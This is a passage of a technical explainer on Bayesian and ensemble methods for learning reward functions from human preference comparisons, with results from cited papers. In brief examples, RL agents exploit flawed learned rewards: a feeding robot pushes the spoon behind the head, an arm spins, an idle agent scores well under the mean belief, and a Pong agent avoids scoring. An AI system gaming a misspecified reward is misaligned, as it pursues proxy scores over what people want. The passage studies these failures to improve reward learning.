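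The general method is *potential shaping*, which assigns any number h(s) to each state s, with h = 0 where the task ends, and adds γ · h(next state) − h(current state) to the reward of each step, where γ is the discount (0.9 here). In the example, h is 5 in the hall and 0 elsewhere. In the discounted sum over a complete trajectory, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only −h(starting state).

Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, with known β, leave exactly two things open: shaping in which h is the same at every starting state, and the reward of steps that the robot can never reach. Shaping does not change which behaviour is optimal, so it does not affect an agent trained in the same environment. Comparing fragments of every length, down to a single step against no step at all, leaves open only the rewards of steps that are impossible in that environment.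 Those undetermined rewards become a problem if the robot moves to an environment where such steps can happen.

### Rewards that fit every comparison asked

The ambiguities above remain even if people answer every possible question. In practice, a dataset contains only some of the possible comparisons, so two reward functions can also rank everything in the dataset the same way but differ on behaviour that nobody was shown.

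Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they trained a neural network to learn a reward from 52,326 comparisons answered by a program that knew the true reward. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true one.

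| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The agents optimised the learned reward successfully. On the feeding task, the agent trained on the learned reward scored 277 by that reward but −27 by the true reward, while the agent trained on the true reward scored 124 by the learned reward and 129 by the true one. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth predicted the comparison answers about as well as the absolute distance did. The network learned the signed distance, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon towards and even behind the person's head. In the reaching task, speed was slightly correlated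 with reward in the data, and the arm learned to spin.

Tien and colleagues call this *causal confusion*, meaning that the reward model relies on something that merely accompanies what the person wants. They found that irrelevant inputs, noisy answers and missing information all made it worse. When they hid the food from the reward model in the feeding task, the success rate fell from 97% to 4%, although an agent with the same restricted view learned to feed properly when trained on the true reward. High validation accuracy did not reliably predict good behaviour. With noisy answers, some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5% that were trained on less data.

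A single comparison with the spoon behind the head would help, whereas more comparisons with the spoon in front would not. A learner that considered both distance rules plausible could find that comparison, because the rules predict different answers to it. An approximation to the posterior therefore needs to include reward functions that differ away from the data. A set of separately trained networks can include such functions. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and size, and the models had almost the same accuracy on familiar data (69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, for mid-sized models judging summaries). Yet when two models that started from different pretraining runs scored 16 new responses, they gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time.

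### Several raters, one reward

So far the person has had one reward function, and the likelihood has correctly described how it produces answers. Crowd-sourced datasets mix answers from many people, which makes the likelihood wrong. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following.

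Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Its users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and value other content at 1 and the grant information at 0, while the remaining 20% value the grant information at 20 and the other content at 0. The grant information is worth 4 on average and the other content 0.8. But 80% of users choose the other content, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives it a reward ln 4 ≈ 1.39 higher. More answers narrow the belief around 1.39, a gap that matches no user's values, and every member of an ensemble would converge on it too.

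Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with unlimited data on random pairs, the standard fit ranks items by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an item beats another. This ranking agrees with the ranking by average utility if the hidden variation has the same distribution for every item, but can differ from it otherwise. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the average from comparisons. For instance, if low-income users in the example valued the grant information at 2 instead of 20, its average would be 0.4 and the other content would be the better choice, but every user would still give the same answers.

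One remedy is to learn several reward functions. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) models a population as M groups, each with its own linear reward and an unknown share of the answers. The likelihood of an answer is the average of the groups' likelihoods, weighted by their shares. A random walk draws samples from the joint belief over reward weights and shares.

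Pairwise comparisons cannot, in general, identify groups of raters with different preferences. Suppose half the raters have weights w and half have −w. For every pair of items A and B, the two groups' probabilities of picking A add up to 1, so the mixture picks A exactly half the time, as would a population indifferent between all items. Rankings of three items can separate these cases, because the item in the middle for both groups will rarely come first. Myers and colleagues therefore ask people to rank K items, and show that, with unlimited answers, this identifies M groups whenever M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!, which for two groups means ranking at least six items.

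In simulations with two groups and 15 rankings, the error of the two-group learner fell steadily, while the median error of a learner with a single reward function barely changed. The method requires specifying the number of groups in advance, though a designer can try several values. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) takes a related approach and proves that choices among three options identify both the average rewards and how they vary together across people.

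### A mean and a variance for each reward

It is cheaper to keep one network and have it output two numbers for each item, a mean μ and a standard deviation s. In the version by Siththaranjan and colleagues,

P(A over B) = F( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) ),

where F is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic. A response that divides raters will lose about as often to a poor response as to an excellent one, and a large s explains that pattern.

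"Distributional Preference Learning" tests whether a reward model can detect hidden differences in raters' instructions, using a public dataset in which some raters judged how helpful a chatbot's responses were and others how harmless. The visible text explained 0.89 of the variation in reward for the helpfulness comparisons alone, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the two combined, so the model did detect the difference. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on both sets preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. A model that output a full distribution over reward levels did so 13% of the time when responses were scored by the low 1% tail of that distribution, though accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

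The bell curve can describe a divided population poorly. In the example, the values people place on the grant information have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 8, though nobody values it near 4. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that disagreement in two datasets with repeated ratings was often clustered or polarised in this way.

This variance, whatever its shape, describes noise in the answers. In the grant example, the fit settles where F equals 0.8, which makes the mean gap 0.84 times the combined standard deviation. Ten million more answers with the same split would leave that ratio unchanged, whereas doubt about the reward would have vanished. If the learner has seen only one answer about a pair, the likelihood is highest when the gap is enormous relative to the standard deviation, so the fit pushes s down where there is the least evidence. Siththaranjan and colleagues state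 that their model does not represent uncertainty from limited data. The scale is also still undetermined, since doubling every μ and every s leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot determine μ and s, but that comparisons plus two extra labels per response can. Each label gives how likely the response's reward is to exceed a fixed threshold.

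Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* that the distinction matters less in practice. They concede that the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to tell apart, but say that training should discard a prediction when either is high. They learn a mean and variance from ratings of single responses, which, unlike comparisons, fix the reward's offset, and they use an ensemble of three such models to capture uncertainty about the reward.

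Their results give little evidence about whether the variance is any good. The version trained by maximum likelihood scored below an otherwise identical model without a variance on a standard benchmark (91.7 against 92.0 from one starting model, 87.6 against 88.3 from another). The version that beat it draws a reward from the bell curve and minimises the squared error against the rating. On average that loss is the squared error of the mean plus the variance, so training pushes the variance towards zero however much the raters disagree.

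Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, make the stronger claim that a mean and variance learned from comparisons can detect both kinds of uncertainty. They average the Bradley–Terry probability over the bell curves of the two responses, and measure a response's uncertainty by how much its curve overlaps with those of other responses. When they reversed a growing share of the training labels, this overlap rose until half were reversed and then fell, as a measure of answer noise should. The overlap was also higher on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese text than on ordinary chat, while the spread of a five-member ensemble hardly changed.

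That second result is the best evidence that such a model can detect unfamiliar inputs, but overlap can increase either because the variances grow or because the means move closer together. Two curves with standard deviation 1 overlap by 0.61 if their means are 2 apart and by 1 if their means coincide. A network that gives all unfamiliar text similar scores will therefore look uncertain even if its variances have not changed. The ensemble's figure was the spread of raw reward values, which offsets can distort unless the members are centred. The training loss does not require a larger variance on text the network has never seen, so the effect may not carry over to other models or data.

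A measure that mixes both kinds of uncertainty may be good enough for discarding doubtful training examples. It works badly for choosing questions, because users will keep splitting 80 to 20 over the grant information however often the learner asks.

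## Making only part of the reward model Bayesian

To choose good questions, a learner needs to measure its uncertainty about the reward itself. Several methods do this with nearly exact inference by keeping the number of uncertain quantities small. A designer can put a probability distribution directly on reward functions, without using a neural network. Alternatively, the designer can train a network, freeze its features, and apply Bayes' rule only to the final layer, treating the features as if they were written by hand.

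### A distribution over functions

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. For any finite list of items, it gives their rewards a joint Gaussian distribution, and a function known as the *kernel* sets how strongly the rewards of two items vary together. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = s² · exp(−|x − x′|²),

which gives nearby items similar rewards and distant items unrelated ones. The designer chooses how large and how smooth the rewards should be, so the prior has none of the hidden side effects of a normal prior on network weights.

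Chu and Ghahramani (2005) adapted the method to comparisons in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*. The unknowns are the rewards f of the items that people have compared, and the prior on f is a Gaussian with covariance matrix K, which the kernel fills in. The answers contribute a probability for each choice that depends on the difference of two rewards. (Chu and Ghahramani use the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as the logistic.) Multiplying a Gaussian by these S-shaped curves does not give another Gaussian, so the posterior has no exact formula. They look instead for the most probable f by minimising

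−Σ ln P(answer | f) + ½ fᵀK⁻¹f.

They prove that this function is convex, so any minimum is the global one. They then apply the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on that minimum. The Gaussian's covariance is (K⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹, where Λ is the curvature that the answers contribute.

This removes the two peaks from the example of the two-lane road. With the same answers (position 1 beats 0 and −1 beats 0), the logistic likelihood, β = 1 and s² = 4, the most probable rewards are 0.24 at the centre of each lane and −1.07 on the line between them. The earlier model allowed only one favourite position, while this one can give both lanes a high reward. The answers change the mean of the gap between a lane and the line from 0 to 1.31, and its standard deviation from 2.25 to 1.65. At x = 4, far from anything the person judged, the standard deviation of the gap to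 the right lane falls only from 2.83 to 2.68, because a Gaussian process with this kernel returns to its prior far from the data.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) applied the method to robots in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*. Their kernel removes the arbitrary offset by subtracting a term that fixes the reward of one reference behaviour at zero. The variance of any other behaviour's reward then measures uncertainty about the difference between that reward and the reference's.

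Their test was the ten-person mini-golf study that also appears in Bıyık's thesis. With questions chosen for their information gain, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of held-out answers and the linear model predicted 62%. The difference is about six answers, since each person answered five test questions. The Gaussian process also scored 62% with random questions, so flexibility alone did not improve prediction, but it did improve the robot's play. On a nine-point scale, people rated the robot's final shot 6.9 with the Gaussian process and chosen questions, 5.1 with the Gaussian process and random questions, and 3.4 with the linear model.

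### What a Gaussian process costs

Chu and Ghahramani point out that the time to compute the posterior grows with the cube of the number of distinct items. The computation uses a matrix with one row per item, so if people judge 50 responses in all 1,225 possible pairs, the matrix is only 50 by 50. Robot learners usually show two new trajectories in each comparison, so N comparisons produce a matrix with 2N rows, and doubling the number of comparisons multiplies the work by eight.

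In a longer paper, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) report that their method took about 83 seconds to pick each question from 1,000 stored trajectories, and that runs beyond 200 questions required too much computation. Searching through pairs probably took much of that time, since a variant that fixed one of the two trajectories in advance took 0.12 seconds.

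The number of features is a tighter limit. When the simulated person's true reward was linear, the Gaussian process caught up with the linear model on tasks with two and four features, but it was still behind after 200 questions on a swimming robot with ten features. With more features, the model learns about a smaller share of the feature space from each answer. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that someone still has to design the features, since using the raw trajectory as input is usually unrealistic.

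*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the framework to people who cannot tell close options apart and to people with several conflicting goals. The framework still needs a kernel that measures similarity sensibly. Nobody knows how to write one by hand for camera images or paragraphs of text, but neural networks are good at learning a similarity measure from data.

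### Bayesian REX

In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) describe Bayesian REX, a method in which a network learns the features and the reward is then treated as linear in them. They tested it on Atari video games, giving the learner 12 recordings of mediocre play and the ranking of each pair, 66 comparisons in all. The rankings came from the true game score, which the learner never saw, rather than from human judges.

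A network first learns to turn each screen into 64 numbers, φ(s). Part of its training is to predict the rankings. With so few comparisons, the features could overfit and miss things that matter, so Brown and colleagues added four tasks that need no human answers:

- predicting which action led from one screen to the next
- predicting the next screen
- estimating how many steps separate two screens
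- redrawing the screen from the 64 numbers

They then froze everything except the final layer. The reward of a screen becomes w · φ(s), and the reward of a recording is

R(τ) = Σ w · φ(s) = w · Σ φ(s) = w · Φ(τ).

The sum Φ(τ) does not depend on w, so the learner computes it once for each recording, stores it, and no longer needs the game footage. Each step of the random walk proposes a new w, takes its dot product with each of the 12 stored vectors of 64 numbers, and evaluates the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the 66 comparisons. This takes 768 multiplications plus a little other arithmetic.

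The walk drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, without using its graphics processor. An older Bayesian method, which infers rewards from demonstrations, has to train a new game-playing agent for each sample, and training each agent took more than ten hours on a graphics card.

Brown and colleagues trained some agents on the average reward over the belief and others on the single most probable reward. The table compares their true game scores with those of T-REX, an earlier method that fits one reward network to the same rankings.

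| Game | Best demonstration | Average over the belief | Most probable reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

In 2020 this work showed that Bayesian inference over a reward could work from raw images. It is weaker evidence that the uncertainty helped the agents. Averaging many linear rewards gives a single linear reward with the average w, so the agent in that column was trained without using the spread of the belief. The gains over T-REX may also come partly from the extra training tasks. Averaging helped most clearly in Enduro, where the most probable reward did far worse than the average.

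The spread was useful for checking agents' behaviour. An agent's expected reward is w times its expected feature sums, so one multiplication scores the agent under every sampled reward. Brown and colleagues took the 5th percentile of these scores as a cautious lower bound. In Beam Rider, they evaluated an agent that did nothing and so survived for 99,994 steps, until the emulator timed out. Its true score was zero, but its average score under the belief was 102.5, well above the best partly trained agent's 57.6. The problem showed in the lower bound, which was −1,557 for the agent that did nothing and 31.5 for the other.

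The same test was less clear in Breakout.

| Breakout agent | True score | Mean, first belief | Lower bound, first belief | Mean after two more recordings | Lower bound after two more recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best partly trained agent | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Agent trained on the most probable reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Agent that does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

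The lower bound ranked the strongest player below the agent that never released the ball. Neither agent's play resembled the 12 recordings, and a cautious score penalises unfamiliar behaviour whether it is good or bad. Brown and colleagues added one recording of each agent, ranked the strong player above the original 12 and the idle one below them, and reran the MCMC sampling. This corrected both agents' scores.

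### Deriving the Laplace approximation for a linear head

The final linear layer of a reward model is often called its *head*. If the belief over the head's weights is close enough to Gaussian, the learner can skip the random walk and compute its uncertainty from a formula.

Let z be the list of numbers that the frozen network produces for an item, so that its reward is w · z. For comparison i, let ψᵢ be the z of the preferred item minus the z of the other. Give each weight an independent normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ, and set β = 1. The negative logarithm of the posterior is then, up to a constant,

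L(w) = −Σᵢ ln σ(w · ψᵢ) + (λ/2)|w|².

Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights finds the minimum, ŵ. The slope there is zero, so close to ŵ the function looks like a bowl:

L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ).

H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives at ŵ. A density whose negative logarithm is a bowl-shaped quadratic is Gaussian. Here the Gaussian has mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹, so a steeper bowl gives a narrower distribution.

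To find H, differentiate twice. The slope of −ln σ(u) is σ(u) − 1, and the slope of that is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)). Since u = w · ψ, each derivative brings out one factor of ψ. The prior term contributes λ along every axis, which gives

H = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ψᵢψᵢᵀ + λI, with pᵢ = σ(ŵ · ψᵢ).

The outer product ψψᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is ψ_a times ψ_b. It adds steepness only along the direction in which the two items differ. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 when the model gives each answer a probability of 50%, and about 0.01 when it gives one answer a probability of 99%. A comparison whose answer the model predicts with near certainty therefore narrows the belief very little.

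The reward of an item with features z has standard deviation √(zᵀH⁻¹z), and the gap between two items has standard deviation √(ψᵀH⁻¹ψ).

In the earlier example of a car with features for speed and comfort, the person's first answer had ψ = (1, −1). With λ = 1, the fit is ŵ = (0.34, −0.34), the model gives that answer a probability of 0.66, and its factor is 0.22. When one drive is better by a unit of speed and the other by a unit of comfort, the standard deviation of the gap falls from 1.41 to 1.18. When one drive is better by a unit on both features, it stays at 1.41, because the answer gave no information about that direction.

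The choice between the two standard deviations matters in practice. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback), take their features from a language model with its last layer removed and use the standard deviation of the gap between two responses. *RewardUQ* computes a standard deviation for each response separately. Suppose two responses to one prompt have z = (5, 1) and z = (5, 0), where the first number describes the prompt. Comparisons within a prompt give no information about the weight on that number. If they have added 24 to the curvature of the other weight, each response has a standard deviation of about 5, while the gap between them has one of 0.2. The larger figure comes almost entirely from uncertainty about the offset between prompts, which is harmless because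 it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

### Why the sum needs recomputing

Each factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) depends on ŵ, and every new answer moves ŵ. When the person in the car example gives the other answer, with ψ = (−1, 2), the fit moves to (0.13, 0.27). The model then gives the opening answer a probability of 0.47 instead of 0.66, and its factor rises from 0.22 to 0.25. To keep H correct, the learner has to recompute it from every past comparison after each update. With 512 features and 10,000 comparisons, that takes about 2.6 billion multiplications, plus a matrix inversion.

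If the learner drops the factors, each answer simply adds ψψᵀ to H, and a standard identity updates the inverse directly:

H⁻¹ becomes H⁻¹ − (H⁻¹ψ)(H⁻¹ψ)ᵀ / (1 + ψᵀH⁻¹ψ).

With 512 features, this takes well under a million multiplications, regardless of how many answers came before. Das and colleagues use the full factors in their theory but, according to *RewardUQ*, omit them in practice to save computation. The benchmark also omits them.

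Dropping the factors overstates how much the learner has found out. No factor exceeds 0.25, so the shortcut counts every answer as at least four times as informative as it was. After both answers in the car example, the standard deviation of the one-for-one trade is 0.90 with the factors and 0.58 without them. Rescaling the result can correct the average error but not the differences between comparisons. An answer that the model predicted with 99% probability should add about a hundredth of ψψᵀ to H, but the shortcut adds all of it. Without the factors, H depends only on which pairs the learner showed, so a hundred answers that the model was almost certain of narrow the belief as much as a hundred answers on similar pairs that it was unsure about.

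### Laplace on a small head

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applied the approximation to a reward model built from a small language model, Pythia-70M. The model's head has about 512 parameters, few enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The researchers used the resulting uncertainty to choose which pairs of responses to compare, and measured how often the reward model picked the better response in unseen pairs. The comparisons came from another reward model instead of human judges.

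| Training comparisons | Runs | Laplace head, best setting | Standard method, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 3 | 59.7% | 56.1% |
| 3,500 | 1 | 63.5% | 54.9% |

All five settings of the selection rule beat the standard method at both sizes. The evidence for the uncertainty estimates is weaker. Guessing would score 50%, the larger test is a single run, and the standard method did slightly worse with more data, which suggests the results are quite noisy. The best setting in the larger test also chose strong rivals without giving any weight to uncertainty, though the favourite in each pair still came from a random draw from the belief. The setting that chose rivals purely by uncertainty reached 58.7%.

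Cercola and colleagues also compared their method with a Gaussian process on a mathematical task, finding the lowest point of a curved valley from comparisons alone. In two dimensions, their method's final error was 44% lower on average. In ten dimensions, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 of the planned 4,000 comparisons. A matrix for 1,300 items needs only about 14 megabytes, so the failure may reflect the implementation more than the method. They considered the 50-dimensional version infeasible for the Gaussian process, and their own method was still improving when the run reached its ten-hour limit.

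For their language-model result, Cercola and colleagues describe the network behind the head as frozen, but they also report fine-tuning its last two layers, about 6 million parameters. They kept a belief over 512 of those parameters and treated the rest as known.

### Laplace on adapters

The designer can treat more of the network as uncertain by limiting what training can change. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, keeps a large weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. A W₀ with 4,096 rows and columns has about 17 million weights, while rank-8 adapters add 65,536.

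Laplace-LoRA trains these adapters in the usual way and then places a Gaussian around their fitted values. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) gives the Gaussian's covariance as Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹, where F is the Fisher information, a measure of curvature. For comparisons, F has the same form as the sum in H, but with ψ replaced by the difference between the two responses' gradients. A response's gradient J lists how much its reward would change if each adapter weight moved slightly. For a linear head, J is z. The method then treats the reward as linear in the adapter weights around the fitted point, so the reward's variance is JΣJᵀ. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) used this variance to counter overoptimisation in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, and note that predicting with the linear version commonly works better than sampling adapter weights from the Gaussian.

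The full curvature matrix is too large even for adapters. The matrix A in the example has 32,768 entries, so its curvature matrix has over a billion. The usual remedy is a Kronecker factorisation, which *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes as combining one matrix for the covariance of a layer's inputs with another for its outputs. This reduces the billion entries to about 17 million. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that these factors still take so much memory that Laplace-LoRA has to compress them further. Laplace-LoRA also needs a backward pass through the model for every prediction, which adds a lot of computation for a reward model that scores many responses during training.

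### Certainty about the frozen part

All these methods compute uncertainty as if the fixed part of the model were correct. If the frozen features of a driving reward leave out the gap to the car in front, two drives that differ only in that gap have ψ = 0, so the standard deviation of their reward difference is 0 and the model treats them as equally good with complete certainty. A Gaussian process whose inputs omit the gap has the same flaw.

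Features can also be present but misleading, like the signed distance from spoon to mouth in the feeding task that Tien and colleagues studied. Moving the spoon from 10 cm in front of the mouth to the mouth gives ψ = −10, and so does moving it from the mouth to 10 cm behind. A linear head on that feature alone therefore assigns both moves the same expected gain and the same uncertainty, although the comparisons cover only the first. A Gaussian process on the same distance, with the kernel above, would be more uncertain behind the mouth because no comparisons came from there.

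A Gaussian on the adapters allows the features to vary a little, because the adapters sit inside the network. But it covers only the neighbourhood of one fitted solution, so it misses any other peak in the posterior that uses a different feature, such as absolute distance.

The frozen part therefore has to be good before Bayesian inference starts. In *RewardUQ*, heads on a frozen general-purpose language model did worse than methods that fine-tuned the network. The heads improved significantly when the frozen model had already been trained on preferences, but that training used about 26 million pairs, more than a robot's owner would have.

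Bayesian REX used the same 66 comparisons to train the features and then to compute the belief over w. This counts the comparisons as new evidence even though they had already shaped the features, so the belief is probably narrower than it should be. Retraining the features as answers come in helps keep them up to date, but the learner then has to recompute every stored sum and outer product, and its uncertainty still depends on the features from the latest training run.

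## Ensembles and dropout as approximate posteriors

A Bayesian last layer does not capture uncertainty about the features beneath it. The simplest way to include that uncertainty is to train the whole reward model several times and check where the copies' predictions differ. *RewardUQ* describes such ensembles as the most common way to estimate uncertainty in reward models for language, and newer methods that train agents from comparisons, such as *UBP2* (2026), also use them.

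### Building an ensemble and reading it

Each member of an ensemble is an ordinary reward model trained on the comparisons. The members differ because their starting weights and the order of their training data are random. Some designers also use *bootstrapping*, which trains each member on N comparisons drawn with replacement from the original N. Each member's sample then repeats some comparisons and leaves out about 37% of the originals.

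An ensemble of five full language models takes five times the computation of a single model, both to train and to score each response. Designers therefore often share one pretrained network across the ensemble and give each member its own small head or set of LoRA adapters. Separate heads add little computation, but they all miss any information that the shared network leaves out.

For K members with rewards r₁, …, r_K, the usual summary is

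mean = (1/K) Σ r_k, spread = √( Σ (r_k − mean)² / (K − 1) ).

Offsets between ensemble members can distort the spread of their raw rewards, so it is safer to compute the spread of the reward gap between two items. Even then, the result depends on how the learner uses this gap. In the earlier example of a car learning how fast its owner likes to merge, five members might give these probabilities.

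| Question | Members' probabilities for the first speed | Votes | Standard deviation | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.9 or 25.1 mph | 0.52, 0.51, 0.51, 0.49, 0.48 | 3 to 2 | 0.02 | 0.001 bits |
| 21 or 29 mph | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 3 to 2 | 0.36 | 0.34 bits |

The two questions look equally uncertain by vote count. The last column subtracts each member's own answer noise, and by that measure only the second question is worth asking. *UBP2* similarly treats plain disagreement as a mixture of epistemic uncertainty and answer noise, and uses a measure that separates them for its reward models.

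### The 2017 design

The modern reward ensemble goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained neural network reward models on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, given in under an hour.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trained three reward networks, each on its own bootstrap sample, with a fraction 1/e of the data (about 37%) held out to check for overfitting. It normalised each network's output separately, which removes the arbitrary offset and scale, and then averaged the three. To choose questions, it drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had each network predict the winner of each pair, and showed people the pairs whose predictions varied most across the networks.

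Christiano and colleagues call using ensemble disagreement to estimate uncertainty about the reward "a crude approximation". If each of three networks only votes for one option in a pair, the networks either all agree or split two to one. Every split pair then has the same level of disagreement, so the votes can't be used to rank the split pairs.

Christiano and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts removed, using 700 simulated answers per robot task (averaged over five runs) and 5,500 per Atari game (averaged over three). One version kept the ensemble but picked questions at random, so comparing it with the full system isolates the effect of the rule for choosing questions. They report that the rule hurt performance in some tasks, and say that questions would ideally be chosen by the expected value of the information in the answer. Another version used a single network,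 also with random questions, and comparing it with the random ensemble isolates the effect of averaging several networks.

When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the networks learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so its rallies went on indefinitely. Three networks trained on the same early clips can all fail to learn the same part of the reward, and their disagreement won't reveal the gap.

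### Monte Carlo dropout

*Dropout* is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at every step, usually to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also does this when the network makes predictions. Each random choice of units, or *mask*, gives a slightly different reward function, so a hundred passes through one trained network yield a hundred-member ensemble. *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015) interprets training with dropout as *variational inference*, which searches a simple family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior.

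The dropout distribution doesn't narrow as evidence arrives. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that copying every data point any number of times leaves it unchanged. The paper calls the result "somewhat contrived", but a small example shows why it matters for comparisons.

Suppose that one weight sets the reward gap between a smooth drive and a fast one, and that dropout switches its unit off half the time. An owner picks the smooth drive in four comparisons out of five. The gap is 0 when the unit is off, whatever the weight is, and the best-fitting gap when it is on is ln 4 = 1.39. The dropout belief is therefore 0 or 1.39 with equal probability, which has a standard deviation of 0.69. After 500 answers with the same split, the best fit and the standard deviation are unchanged. Under a Laplace approximation with a flat prior, the standard deviation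 falls from 1.12 after five answers to 0.11 after 500.

A learner that uses this belief to choose questions would estimate that asking about the pair a 500th time yields 0.07 bits of information, the same as the fifth time. Lowering the dropout rate from 50% to 10% would cut the standard deviation to 0.42 without any new evidence. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) makes the same criticism of the rate, which it calls arbitrary. It adds that the dropout belief consists of one point for each mask, so it always has several separate peaks, even when the true posterior has one.

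*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021) compares ensembles to last-layer dropout on five control tasks. The learner chose pairs from a stored dataset, and a program with access to the true reward supplied the preferences. Scores are scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and an agent trained on the true reward gets 100, and each score is the average of three runs.

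| Task | Random questions | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

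The ensemble beat dropout in all ten matched comparisons, and dropout beat random questions in only one of ten. Each figure comes from only three runs, but the pattern is consistent enough to count against dropout. The ensemble's advantage over random questions is less certain. Shin and colleagues write that ensemble disagreement outperformed the random baseline on all five tasks, but in their table random questions beat it by 21 points on merging traffic.

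Dropout can still be useful as a heuristic. In *RewardUQ*, applying it just before the final layer of a fine-tuned language model was among the methods that beat heads on a frozen general-purpose model.

### The argument that an ensemble is Bayesian

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that ensembles are a way to do Bayesian averaging, though researchers had long described them as a practical alternative to Bayesian methods. The argument has four steps when applied to rewards.

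1. When the answers leave several reward functions plausible, a prediction should average over all of them, weighted by their posterior probabilities, instead of betting on one.
2. Nobody can compute that average for a neural network, so every method replaces it with a finite set of weight settings. The aim is an accurate average, and two settings that compute the same function add little to it. A good set therefore covers functions that differ, even if its points are not true posterior samples.
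3. Training from different random starts tends to end in different peaks of the posterior. Each run gives a function that fits the answers well, and functions from different peaks often differ on new inputs.
4. So the average of the members' predictions approximates the posterior average:

P(A over B | answers) ≈ (1/K) Σ σ( r_k(A) − r_k(B) ).

In the two-lane example, training runs that start from random positions split between the lanes, and the average over them rewards both.

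Wilson and Izmailov tested how well ensembles approximate the Bayesian predictive distribution on a one-dimensional curve-fitting problem, small enough that 200 combined runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave a near-exact answer. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that answer than a variational method that stayed within one peak of the posterior. Adding networks quickly reduced the ensemble's error, while drawing more samples from the variational method hardly helped.

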